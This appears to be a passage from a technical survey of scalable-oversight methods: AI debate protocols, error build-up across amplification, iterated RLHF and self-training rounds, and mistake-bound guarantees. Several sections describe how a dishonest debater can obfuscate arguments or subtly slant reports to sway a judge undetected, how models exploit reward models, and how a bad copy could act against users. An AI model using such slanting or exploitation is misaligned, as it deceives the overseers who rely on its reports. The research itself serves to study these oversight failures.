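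*Completeness* means that an honest Alice does well against any Bob. In the example of the 90 studies with a single level of splitting, the stakes are 1/16, 1/4 and 1. Alice correctly says that the reservoir will fill, but Bob puts the probability at 0.6 instead of 1. This reduces Alice's first reward by 0.4 × 1/16 = 0.025. If Bob then gives honest probabilities for the studies, they imply that the reservoir will certainly fill, and Alice receives 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1. If he instead keeps his probabilities consistent with 0.6, they must give the conclusion a 0.4 probability of failing. With ρ = 4, his probability for at least one study must then be wrong by 0.1 or more. Alice picks that study, the judge confirms it, and she receives 0.1. Either way, Bob does 0.075 worse than if he had been honest.

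In general, Alice earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, or 1/16 here, if she knows the answers to all the sub-claims and has a stable argument. The theorem allows for a small share of questions where she doesn't meet these conditions.

*Soundness* concerns a dishonest Alice. Suppose she splits the search for a factor into ten intervals, each equally likely to contain it. Bob gives a probability of 0.1 that the first interval contains the factor, 1/9 for the second if the first doesn't, and so on up to certainty for the tenth if none of the others does. These probabilities fit his view that the number is composite, although he doesn't know where the factor is. Alice doesn't know either, so she can't reliably pick an interval and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.

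The general proof shows that for every strategy of Alice's there is a Bob whose probabilities she can't tell from the truth, except for a small average gain η. Her average reward is then below

(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

In the example with stakes of 1/16, 1/4 and 1, an Alice who is right on 70% of questions gets at most about 0.044 + η, compared with 0.0625 for an honest Alice. This holds even if her arguments are unstable. But the guarantee covers an average over many questions, and Bob's strategy depends on Alice's. The paper also considers the case where both play close to their best and Bob is strong enough. In that case, if Alice can answer all the sub-claims on 99% of questions and has stable arguments on 99%, she gets fewer than 5% of questions wrong.

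Bob can use Alice's own abilities to produce his probabilities. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the result needs something like "B knows what A knows", and that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

The size of Bob's strategy depends mainly on the number of sub-claims, because he has to keep a probability for every combination of answers, and q sub-claims have 2^q combinations. The size grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q). The exponential factor is 64 for two sub-claims, about a billion for ten and about 10⁸¹ for the 90 studies, so that argument is stable but needs far more computation than is feasible. An argument with three sub-claims, any two of which are enough, would need far less, with a factor of 512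 and a ρ of only 1.5 when all three are true. The size also grows as 1/η², and η has to be small compared with 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, which is 1/256 at depth three with ρ = 4.

Even where a suitable Bob is small enough, the proof shows only that he exists. It builds him with a procedure that nobody can run, because it needs the true answers at every step. Training would have to find a good opponent by other means.

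### Random checks

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) replace Bob's probabilities with random checks. Alice splits the claim and gives a yes-or-no answer for every sub-claim, and these answers must imply her conclusion. Bob calculates ρ for those answers. If ρ exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and the debate continues with that one. At the bottom, Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

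In the reservoir example, Bob picks one of the 60 favourable studies. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least 15 of those 60 answers must be false, so he has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a false one.

The same reasoning works for any rule. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false answers would reverse it, so those answers form a sensitive block. The block has weight at least 1, and the total weight is at most ρ, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. The same bound holds at each of the d levels, so a false conclusion loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ per run, whatever Alice does.

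At depth three, with an error of 0.001 at the bottom, different values of ρ give these results:

| ρ | Limit on the error in the conclusion | Chance of catching a false conclusion in one run, at least | Runs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 1/8 | 35 |
| 4 | 0.064 | 1/64 | 293 |
| 10 | None below 1 | 1/1,000 | 4,603 |
| 50 | None below 1 | 1/125,000 | About 576,000 |

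Checking every reading behind the 90 studies would take 90³ = 729,000 judgments, compared with 293 at ρ = 4. In general, for a question of length n, the probability that about ρᵈ log n runs catch a false conclusion approaches 1 as n grows.

This guarantee covers each question separately, unlike the one for prover-estimator debate. Honesty is also a *dominant strategy* for both players, meaning it is each player's best policy whatever the other does. Bob doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false, or even to be as capable as Alice, as long as he can calculate the weights. He can write them down immediately for a majority vote, but for an arbitrary rule he has to solve a linear program, which may have a condition for each of exponentially many sensitive blocks.

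The proof treats the judge's answers as correct by definition. If the judge makes a random error once in 1,000 checks, an honest Alice has about a 25% chance of losing at least one of the 293 runs. The council can still tell an honest Alice from a dishonest one by counting losses, because an honest Alice loses about one run in 1,000 and a dishonest one at least about one in 64. This works as long as the judge's error rate is well below 1/ρᵈ or, equivalently, the limit on the error in the conclusion (0.064 here) is well below 1.

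Counting doesn't help against mistakes that the judge makes every time. When a reader raised this problem under the 2025 post, Irving replied that debate is a way to speed up the evaluation of a huge computation. If people have a systematic bias, he said, the full computation may already be unsafe, no matter how well debate reproduces it.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other method can do much better using only questions to the judge, even if the checker can see the whole tree of claims and has an honest Bob to help. If every step has a ρ of at least 4 and the questions at the bottom are all different, the checker needs at least 63 questions (0.98 × 64, rounded up) to be right 99% of the time at depth three. With fewer, there is always some set of bottom answers that would reverse the conclusion and that the checker is too unlikely to examine.

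*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes having a single AI prove its answers, without an opponent. One of its results covers computations that stay correct when a small share of the human judgments are wrong. Li and colleagues show that this condition also limits ρ. The majority result across the 90 studies can change only if at least a sixth of the answers are wrong, so ρ is at most 6. Their method lowers this bound to 4 by concentrating the checks on the 60 favourable studies.

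### What the judge has to read

The judge needs to do much less if Bob can always find the flaw. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose a calculation has about a million steps, each combining two bits, and Alice writes out the result of every step. Bob points to a step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads 20 bits to identify the step, one for its result and two for its inputs, 23 in all.

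For a calculation with s steps of this kind, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge needs to read at least log₂ n bits. Letting the judge check at random lowers this minimum by at most three bits. *Debate is efficient with your time* gives a figure of around 20 bits for a million-bit input.

These counts assume debaters with unlimited computing power. The 63-question minimum applies when there may be nobody who knows where the flaw is, so it doesn't conflict with the 23-bit count. The paper leaves open how many bits the judge would have to read if the debaters had limited computing power.

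An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, works for debaters with limited computing power and requires only a fixed number of human judgments. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the honest debater needs at most a logarithmic factor more computation than it takes to solve the problem. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument, which for the reservoir would mean all 729,000 readings, even though the judge looks at only a few.

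### True claims with delicate arguments

Prover-estimator debate and random checks can both reject a true claim if every available argument for it is delicate. Suppose the dam is safe only if all 50 drains work, and they all do. Then ρ is 50, so if the agreed limit is 4, Alice loses even though she is right.

ρ falls if the dam can tolerate some failed drains. If any 38 working drains are enough, 13 of the 50 answers have to be wrong before the conclusion fails, and ρ drops from 50 to about 3.8. More inspections don't lower ρ. If three inspectors examine each drain and the majority decides, that extra step has a ρ of 1.5, which raises the total from 50 to 75.

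Barnes objected in the discussion of the 2025 post that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. She had asked for a way to tell honest delicate arguments from dishonest obfuscated ones, but the protocol rejects both. A mathematical proof that needs every step to be correct is also too delicate for it. Barnes hopes for a protocol that can determine when the debaters could find a flaw if there were one. For example, mathematicians can often judge quickly whether a step in the proof of a primality test is right, but they have no quick way to tell which interval contains a factor.

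Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol rejects some true claims. They reply that the protocol can't distinguish true from false conclusions when the arguments are unstable, so it errs on the side of safety. Alice needs only one stable argument, even if her others are unstable. The researchers also think people should distrust any argument that combines many imprecise human judgments and fails if one of them is wrong. For mathematical sub-claims, they suggest that debaters could supply proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and use debate for the less precise sub-claims.

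They call it an optimistic hope that every relevant problem falls into one of these two groups. The drains fit neither, because Lean cannot prove that a drain is clear, and a single blocked drain makes the dam fail. The council can inspect all 50 drains at depth one, but at depth three, with a ρ of 50 at every level, it would need roughly 125,000 judgments.

The lower bound treats the judge as a black box that can only be questioned. In mathematics, some proof methods avoid such limits by using the internal structure of the computation they check. Li and colleagues find it implausible that these methods would work for human judgment, because someone would essentially have to "read the code" behind it. They leave open whether some weaker assumption about the judge could help.

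### Correct verdicts with slanted evidence

A debate can also reach the right verdict and still influence what the judge believes about other matters. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater who correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe. The debater can choose evidence that hints that neglected maintenance is the cause, although nobody asked about the cause.

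In the model, the debater reports a probability at every step of a long computation, and the opponent can stop the debate if a report is too far off. The debater shifts every report by a small amount Δ, upwards if the hidden hypothesis is true and downwards if it is false. A small enough Δ barely affects the chance of winning, but the information the debate reveals about the hypothesis grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until it levels off. With the paper's constants, the verdict is guaranteed to be almost unaffected only if Δ is below 1/2,400. The proof therefore guarantees substantial disclosure only over millions of steps.

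Holland and colleagues partly address this by letting the opponent also challenge the average deviation over the last W steps. The smallest detectable shift is inversely proportional to the square root of W, so detecting shifts half as large requires a window four times as long, which gives the judge more work. A debater who correctly defends a claim without slanting the reports still wins at least 60% of the time, while one with a large enough shift wins at most once in 150 debates. Smaller shifts can still go undetected, and if the council uses the same reviewer for one plan after another, they could affect later verdicts even if every verdict so far has been correct.

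## How training errors pass from one round to the next

The contraction bound assumes that every round applies the rule F exactly. In training, each round adds new copying errors to those from earlier rounds.

Compare the answer book after n rounds of training with the book that n perfect rounds would have produced, and let Eₙ be the largest difference on any question. Suppose training adds an error of at most e per round, and let L be the factor by which a round can multiply the error it inherits. (If F is a contraction, L is its contraction factor q.) Then

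Eₙ ≤ L × Eₙ₋₁ + e.

The error is at most e after one round, Le + e after two and L²e + Le + e after three. Adding up the series gives

Eₙ ≤ e × (1 − Lⁿ)/(1 − L),

or n × e if L is exactly 1. With e = 0.02, the bound develops like this:

| L | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Grows by 0.02 per round |
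| 1.5 | 0.26 | 2.27 | Grows ever faster |

If L is below 1, the error levels off at e/(1 − L). At L = 0.9 this level is 0.2, because each round passes on 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and adds 0.02. More rounds don't lower this level, but halving e halves it. At L = 1.5 the bound passes 1 in the ninth round, and from then on it doesn't limit an error measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

Training error also widens the early bound. If c is the last change, the distance to the final verdict is at most (Lc + e)/(1 − L). The council's last change was 0.03, and with L = 0.5 and no training error, the final verdict had to lie between 0.53 and 0.59. With e = 0.02 it can be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.63, so the council can no longer approve the plan safely. Even if the scores stopped moving, they could still be as much as 0.04 from the final verdict, or 0.2 if L is 0.9.

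These are worst cases, in which all the errors push a score the same way. If the errors were independent, equally likely to go up or down and typically 0.02 in size, they would partly cancel. For L = 1, the typical error after ten rounds would then be about 0.06 instead of 0.2, but for L = 1.5 it would still be about 1. The errors would not cancel if a model overrated reservoirs in every round.

### Voting among copies

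Consulting more assistants can raise L well above 1. Suppose a reviewer needs ten sub-answers to all be right. If each is wrong with probability 0.01, independently of the others, the reviewer is wrong with probability 0.10. A second reviewer who needs ten such reviewers to all be right is wrong with probability 0.63.

Paul Christiano's proposed remedy is *reliability amplification*, which combines several copies of an unreliable agent into a more reliable one. In the simplest version, three copies answer each sub-question and the majority wins. If the copies err independently, each with probability ε, the earlier formula for a majority of three gives an error of 3ε² − 2ε³, or about 0.0003 for ε = 0.01. Ten such sub-answers give the reviewer an error of 0.003, compared with 0.01 for each original copy. Another round reduces it to 0.0003.

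Voting helps only if the copies are fairly reliable to begin with. At ε = 0.05, the reviewer's error after voting is 0.07, and it keeps growing in later rounds. The break-even point for three copies and ten sub-questions is between 0.03 and 0.04. New training errors also keep the error from falling to zero, and if each round adds 0.005, it settles at about 0.006.

Shared failures can cancel the benefit of voting. Suppose each copy is still wrong with probability 0.01, but one failure in ten affects all three. The majority is then wrong with probability 0.001 + 3 × 0.009² = 0.00124, and ten sub-answers bring the reviewer's error to 0.0124, slightly more than the original 0.01. Adding more copies can remove the 0.00024 but not the 0.001. In general, if all copies share a fraction s of their failures and an answer needs k sub-answers, L is at least about k × s, however many copies vote. With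 ten sub-answers, voting can reduce the error only if fewer than one failure in ten is shared.

Copies of one model are likely to share failures because they find the same questions hard. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard result that a majority becomes certain to be right as the number of votes grows, provided each vote is independently right with probability above 0.5. Suppose a model always answers half of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, but is right only 40% of the time on the other, harder half. A single answer is right 70% of the time. A majority vote among 101 copies is right only about 2% of the time on the harder questions, so overall accuracy falls to about 51%.

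Christiano was mainly concerned with a rarer and worse failure, in which a copy acts against its users' interests on every question. He also wanted the method to work for open-ended decisions, where good copies may propose different actions. The copies would therefore discuss the proposals and vote on which ones they approve of. This requires good copies to recognise each other's good proposals. If 99 of 100 possible actions are good and the copies can't tell which, no vote can reduce the chance of a bad action below 1%. A bad copy that is much more capable than the others may also persuade them, and using three copies instead of one nearly triples the chance that at least one is bad.

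### Errors rising through the tree

Both kinds of error appeared in the 2018 amplification experiments. Christiano and colleagues trained a model X on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. X was always less accurate than the amplified judge it imitated. The judge was slightly less accurate at each level of the tree than X was one level below, because it needed several answers from X to all be correct.

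When the task is to track an item through 63 shuffles, each level needs two correct answers from the level below, so L can be as high as 2. If X added an error of 0.01 at each of the five levels, the total error could reach 0.31. The experiments avoided this because X learned the easy questions almost perfectly, and the difficulty rose only when X could predict at least 85% of its training answers. The judge could also look up basic facts without error, and it returned a question mark when the sub-answers were inconsistent.

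Amplification solved all five tasks almost as quickly as direct training on the true answers. It used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that split up the questions, whereas direct training used tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification kept improving until it solved the tasks, which was predictable because the splitting rules guaranteed the right answer.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) ran the first large test on natural text in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise passages of a novel, then to summarise those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. Raters compared each summary only with its immediate input, so people rating later summaries couldn't detect mistakes in earlier ones. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model summarised this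 as a proposal of marriage.

Wu and colleagues tested the models on 40 new books. More than 15% of the best model's summaries scored 5 out of 7 and more than 5% scored 6, but the average score was well below that of human summaries. Ratings for whole books were also lower than those for any single step, which the researchers attribute to errors accumulating up the tree.

More training on the lowest level of the tree improved summaries one level up, but the gains didn't continue to the top. Models trained on one small branch did about as well as models trained on the whole tree, and the last large model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. There was no sign of this decline in the early gains, but it appeared in ratings of the individual steps before the whole-book test.

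### Retraining the reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies reward modelling to language models. Iterated RLHF repeats the process, with human raters comparing answers from the latest model in each round. The raters have no AI assistants, so this is simpler than recursive reward modelling, but errors can pass between rounds in much the same way.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. This let them measure how far the language model was exploiting flaws in the much smaller reward model it trained against. The gap between the two reward models' scores shrank over the rounds. For most methods, gains became small after the third round, and some exploitation remained after the fourth.

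Performance kept improving when every round started again from the original language model. When each round instead continued from the last model, that model exploited the reward model again in round two, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. With restarts, errors can reach the next round only through the data, while continuing also passes them on through the model itself.

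Combining the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample, as was already visible in round two. A developer could have used the early results to choose a method, but a ranking of methods isn't enough to predict how well the best one will eventually perform.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports five rounds of training. Each of the first three rapidly drove an unwanted bias towards 100% of responses. The bias grew more slowly in round four, and round five largely suppressed it because the comparison data had become less biased. Someone extrapolating from the first three rounds would have expected the bias to persist. However, response quality improved less when the bias was lower.

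Retraining can also reinforce errors. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a process in which the language model finds answers that the reward model overrates, and these answers then dominate the data for the next reward model. In a simulation with known true values, standard training first moved towards the best answer and then drifted away from it. This drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true values.

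Their remedy is to train the language model to account for how its answers will change the reward model. In the simplest practical version, an answer's reward includes a multiple of the change in its score between the last two reward models. An answer whose score has just fallen was probably overrated, so this term lowers its reward.

Gauthier and colleagues tested a related version on a small Llama model for 500 rounds, and another AI model compared the results on 817 questions. The corrected model won 242 comparisons against standard training, lost 201 and tied 374. A version that could consult the simulated rater's true preferences while choosing answers won 440 and lost 256. Standard training had therefore left avoidable errors, and the practical correction removed only some of them.

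### Training on the model's own answers

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) came closest to measuring L directly, in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave a model a trait such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, had it write training data, trained a fresh copy of the initial model on that data, and repeated the process. L is about 1 if the trait keeps its strength from one generation to the next, below 1 if it fades, and above 1 if it grows.

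Traits mostly faded or stayed the same. An AI judge scored them from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score had risen by at least 15 points at the fourth generation or later. This happened in 12 of 270 trials in which the models wrote free-form documents. In a similar experiment with chat responses, when there was enough data, a trait persisted for at least 20 generations but did not grow stronger.

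Traits rarely grew, and it was hard to predict when they would. In one case, superstitious optimism grew when the first model learned from 24 examples but almost vanished by the sixth generation when it learned from 26. Growth usually made the text less coherent, and one model ended up producing mostly lucky emojis.

Traits grew much more reliably under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response over another. Each generation continued from the last model and learned to prefer that model's responses to the initial model's, and some traits grew until they reached an extreme. When each generation restarted from the initial model instead, traits grew in only one configuration, and they stopped growing there after the second generation. Restarting thus protected against inherited errors, as it did in iterated RLHF.

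Majority votes can also serve as a training signal, which rewards shared failures. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. On two sets of problems, the model's best results were about as good as those from training on the true answers. On a third set, DAPO, its performance kept pace at first, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on the true answers continued to help.

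After the collapse, the model gave almost the same final answer to every question. The early accuracy curve showed no sign of this, but the reward jumped just as accuracy fell. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of such a shared failure. After 846 training steps, a model answered "0" to both a question about dissolving sugar and one about a spinning wheel. Its reasoning contained the right answer in both cases, but all its attempts ended in 0, so the vote gave them full reward.

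*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, in an idealised setting, rewarding a model's most likely answer to a question drives the probability of that answer towards 1, whether or not it is right. If a model initially gives three answers with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, it will end up almost always giving the first. A user could predict this final verdict by sampling enough answers before training, but wouldn't learn whether it was correct. Real training can go further wrong because learning from one question also affects the others, and the model can end up giving the same answer to all of them.

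One defence is to make the votes less alike. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that accuracy fell sharply in three models trained on majority votes, but remained stable when the training also checked answers against rephrased versions of the questions. Wrong votes don't always cause harm. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), the effect depends on whether the errors across a whole batch of questions share a common component, because errors that push the model in different directions can cancel out. The paper says it is still unsettled when training without correct answers works.

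### Predicting where the gains stop

If L is below 1 and stays constant, the first few rounds determine the plateau. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, propose a forecast of this kind. In their model, a language model improves because it is better at picking the best of its own answers than at producing a good answer directly. Training narrows this gap, so improvement slows down. The model's uncertainty U after t passes through the training data then follows

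U(t) = U∞ + A × e^(−rt),

where U∞ is the plateau, A is the initial distance from it and r is the speed of approach. With each pass, the remaining distance shrinks by the same factor.

This curve fitted ten passes of training on a small model, Phi-4-mini, with an R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. Accuracy on one set of mathematics problems rose from 30% to 45%. Sun and colleagues suggest fitting the curve to the first few passes and using it to decide how long to train. But the reported R² is for a fit to all ten passes, and predicting later passes from the first few is harder.

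A small error in one measurement can cause a much larger error in the predicted plateau. Suppose a score rises from 30 to 36 and then to 39.6. The second increase is 0.6 times the first, so if the pattern continues, the score levels off at 45. If the last measurement had been half a point higher, at 40.1, the ratio would be 0.68 and the predicted plateau 48.9, almost four points higher.

The formula also can't describe a loop that starts getting worse. In *EvoCoT* (2025), a Qwen model that trained on its own reasoning improved from 51.2 to 53.5 and then slipped to 52.9. A weaker Llama model improved slightly in the first round, declined after the second and fell to 19.3 in the third. *ImProver 2* (2026) reports that a model trained to rewrite formal proofs made most of its gains in the first two or three rounds, and then its results levelled off or declined. Different measures of proof quality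 peaked in different rounds.

In a five-round test on medical questions, *Better, Faster* (2026) found that two standard self-training methods improved accuracy at first and then reduced it. A third method, which collected more difficult examples, kept improving accuracy, but by less each round. So the initial rise did not reliably predict whether a method would level off or decline.

A plateau in one round can also be misleading. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) describes a system that searches for programs to solve visual puzzles and then trains on what it finds. With an untrained model, the search stopped improving after about 5,200 attempts, but each round of training raised the level at which the next search stopped improving. A user who mistook the first plateau for the limit of the whole process would have stopped too soon.

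A model's decision to stop does not show that it has reached a limit. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. This involved no training. Two Claude models declared that they had finished in every run, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, usually did so after a few rounds. GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs, and one run that Stroganov extended reached 101 rounds without settling. Whether a run stopped depended more on the model than on the goal it received.

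An outside check on the answers makes it possible to prove more. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, study models that train only on answers that an external checker has accepted. If a model's average accuracy is now x, its accuracy after the next round is, with high probability, at least

1 − γ − a/√(x − b).

Here γ allows for a small share of questions on which the model does far worse than its average. The terms a and b shrink as the number of training questions grows. A better model has more of its answers accepted, which gives it more training data and can raise the guarantee again in the next round.

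Suppose γ = 0.05, a = 0.2 and b is small enough to ignore. From a starting accuracy of 0.5, the guaranteed accuracy rises to 0.67 after one round and 0.71 after two, then levels off at about 0.713. From 0.04, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. A starting accuracy of 0.8 is already above 0.713, so the guaranteed accuracy falls to 0.73 after one round.

Anyone who knows these constants can calculate before training begins where the guarantee will plateau, though the model may do better than the guarantee. The chance that the guarantee fails adds up over the rounds, so a 1% risk per round can become 10% after ten. The guarantee covers average accuracy over many questions, not the accuracy of each verdict.

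## Guarantees that count mistakes instead of bounding each verdict

A guarantee about average accuracy can hold even if the verdict on the water plan is wrong. Learning theory has many such guarantees, which limit the total number of mistakes over a long run of questions but do not identify which answers are wrong.

### Three mistakes in ten questions

Suppose a model must learn the largest yearly tariff rise that the council's reviewer would, after full deliberation, call fair. The council knows that this limit is a whole number from 1% to 8%. Each question names a rise, the model answers "fair" or "unfair", and someone then reveals the right answer. The model keeps a list of the limits that fit all the answers revealed so far and gives the answer that most of them support, choosing "fair" in a tie. Every mistake removes at least half the list, so after three mistakes only the correct limit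 would remain. The model therefore makes at most three mistakes, however many questions the council asks.

This is a *mistake bound*. The Littlestone dimension is the smallest such bound that any deterministic learner can guarantee. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) gives its exact value for many rules of this type. For eight possible limits, it is 3.

Suppose the true limit is 1% and the council asks ten questions. If it starts with rises of 5%, 3% and 2%, the model gets all three wrong and the other seven right. If it starts with seven questions about a 1% rise, the model gets those right, because every limit on the list allows 1%. It then gets 5%, 3% and 2% wrong, so the council is misled three times in a row after seven correct answers, and the bound still holds.

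A bound of three mistakes in ten questions allows 176 placements of the mistakes. The tenth answer is wrong in 46 of them, and the bound gives no probability for any of them. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) write in *Knows What It Knows* that there is "no bound on when the last mistake might be made". The bound settles individual answers only after someone has counted three mistakes, because every later answer must then be right.

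A model with a low mistake bound can also still make the one mistake that matters. Suppose exactly one of a dam's 1,000 joints is faulty. A model that calls every joint sound until someone corrects it makes a single mistake, on the faulty joint. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum) uses a similar example to compare mistake bounds with a stricter rule, under which the model must say "don't know" whenever the remaining possibilities imply different answers. Every answer it gives is then right, but it may say "don't know" about 999 joints. For the tariff limits, it may say "don't know" seven times, or about four times if the council tolerates one mistake.

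Sometimes no rule on the list fits all the revealed answers. Researchers then compare the learner with the best fixed rule in hindsight and call the difference in total mistakes or losses *regret*. If the best rule makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 questions and the learner's regret is at most the square root of the number of questions, the learner makes at most 200 mistakes. Regret per question is at most 0.1 after 100 questions and 0.01 after 10,000, so the learner's average approaches that of the best rule. But all 100 extra mistakes could come one after another.

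### Debaters who don't know the judge

Most theoretical work on debate assumes that the debaters know how the judge decides. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, assume that they have to learn it. A round goes like this:

1. The environment poses a yes-or-no question.
2. A Proposer answers it.
3. The Proposer and a Responder exchange a fixed number of arguments.
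4. The judge reads the exchange and gives a verdict, which both debaters see.

The right answer is the one that a Proposer who knew the judge perfectly could defend against every reply. Nobody tells the debaters what it is, and the verdict is only indirect evidence, because the judge may accept a wrong answer if the Responder misses the objection that would have defeated it. So, unlike the council with the tariff limits, the debaters can't count their own mistakes. They know only that the real judge belongs to a known set of possible judges.

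Lechner and colleagues define a *debate learning dimension* for debaters who cooperate to make as few mistakes as possible. It equals the best mistake bound that a deterministic strategy can guarantee, and it is defined by a game between the debaters and an adversary. In each round, the debaters choose an answer and a complete exchange of arguments, and the adversary chooses a verdict that fits at least one remaining judge. When the game stops, several judges may still fit all the verdicts. The adversary picks the one that makes the most past answers wrong, and the number of wrong answers is the score. The dimension is the highest score the adversary can force. The calculation has to include past mistakes because the debaters never find out which answers were wrong.

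In a simple example, the only question is whether the dam has a fatal fault, and there are eight possible arguments, one for each section. One possible judge always rules "no". Each of the other eight rules "yes" exactly when a debater mentions a different section. The debaters can name two sections per round, so they need four rounds to try them all. If they alternate between answering "yes" and "no", they make two mistakes in those rounds whichever answer is right, and none afterwards. The dimension d is 2 here, and in general 4d arguments of this kind give dimension d.

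### When opposition prevents learning

In a competitive debate, the Proposer loses a round if the verdict goes against its answer, and otherwise the Responder loses. The Responder can't avoid losing when the Proposer has the right answer and arguments that nobody could refute. Lechner and colleagues therefore subtract these rounds from the Responder's losses to get its regret. The Proposer's regret is its number of losses.

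The number of wrong answers is then at most the sum of the two regrets. Suppose that in 1,000 rounds the Proposer loses 30 and the Responder loses 970, 950 of them irrefutable. The Proposer's regret is 30 and the Responder's is 970 − 950 = 20. An irrefutable round never contains a wrong answer, so there are at most 1,000 − 950 = 50 wrong answers, which equals the sum of the regrets.

Training each debater to minimise its losses in the worst case gives no such protection. In the Responder's worst case every round is irrefutable, so all its strategies lose every round and count as equally good, including always agreeing with the Proposer. Lechner and colleagues construct a case with two answers and two arguments in which this leaves at least a quarter of all answers wrong on average. A Responder that minimises regret always objects, which limits the average number of mistakes to at most 1.5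 over the whole run.

Minimising regret can fail too. Suppose the judge always rules correctly on whether the dam is safe, whatever the debaters argue, but the environment can also pose an unlimited number of trick questions. The right answer to each trick question is "no", but to win the round the Proposer has to guess which of two arguments the Responder can't refute. If the environment poses only new trick questions, no Proposer can expect to lose fewer than half its rounds. A Proposer that answers the dam question by flipping a coin each time is therefore as good as any other by worst-case regret. If the council asks only about the dam, this Proposer is wrong half the time, for ever. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, because they always answer "no" to the trick questions and repeat the judge's first verdict on the dam.

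This doesn't prove that opponents have to fail. A Proposer that also repeated the judge's first verdict on the dam would have the same worst-case regret as the coin-flipper and make at most one mistake, but minimising worst-case regret gives no reason to prefer it. Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore training with cooperating debaters. These debaters would share the aim of reducing mistakes, but nobody observes those mistakes, so a developer can't directly reward the debaters for reducing them.

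### No-regret play and the equilibrium answer

Earlier analyses also used regret, but to show that debaters approach an equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing strategy alone. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) models debate as the same game played many times, with a fixed payoff for every pair of moves. Every possible response is a separate move, so there are too many for a player to list. The players therefore consult an oracle, which adds random noise to the payoffs and then finds a good reply to the opponent's past play.

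With N possible moves and T rounds, regret then grows in proportion to √(T ln N). For responses of 1,000 bits, N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and ln N is about 693. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the average regret per round is, up to a constant factor, 0.26 after 10,000 rounds and 0.026 after a million. If both players have low regret, their average play approaches an equilibrium, but their play in the latest round may be far from it.

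*The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) adds the assumption that a small set of r moves, such as grammatical and relevant arguments, always earns more than the rest. Its method finds moves in this set without searching through all N moves. The method also bounds a stricter form of regret, which measures what a player could have gained by consistently replacing each move with another. This bound grows with √(Tr³ log r) and doesn't depend on N.

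Both analyses assume that the equilibrium answer is correct, based on Irving and colleagues' claim that at every equilibrium both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. If a judge reliably falls for a false answer, low regret brings the debaters closer to giving it. Lechner and colleagues do count mistakes against a right answer, but they define that answer as whatever survives every objection before this particular judge. If the judge overrates reservoirs no matter how the debate goes, the overrated score is right by definition.

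### A few wrong verdicts can cause many mistakes

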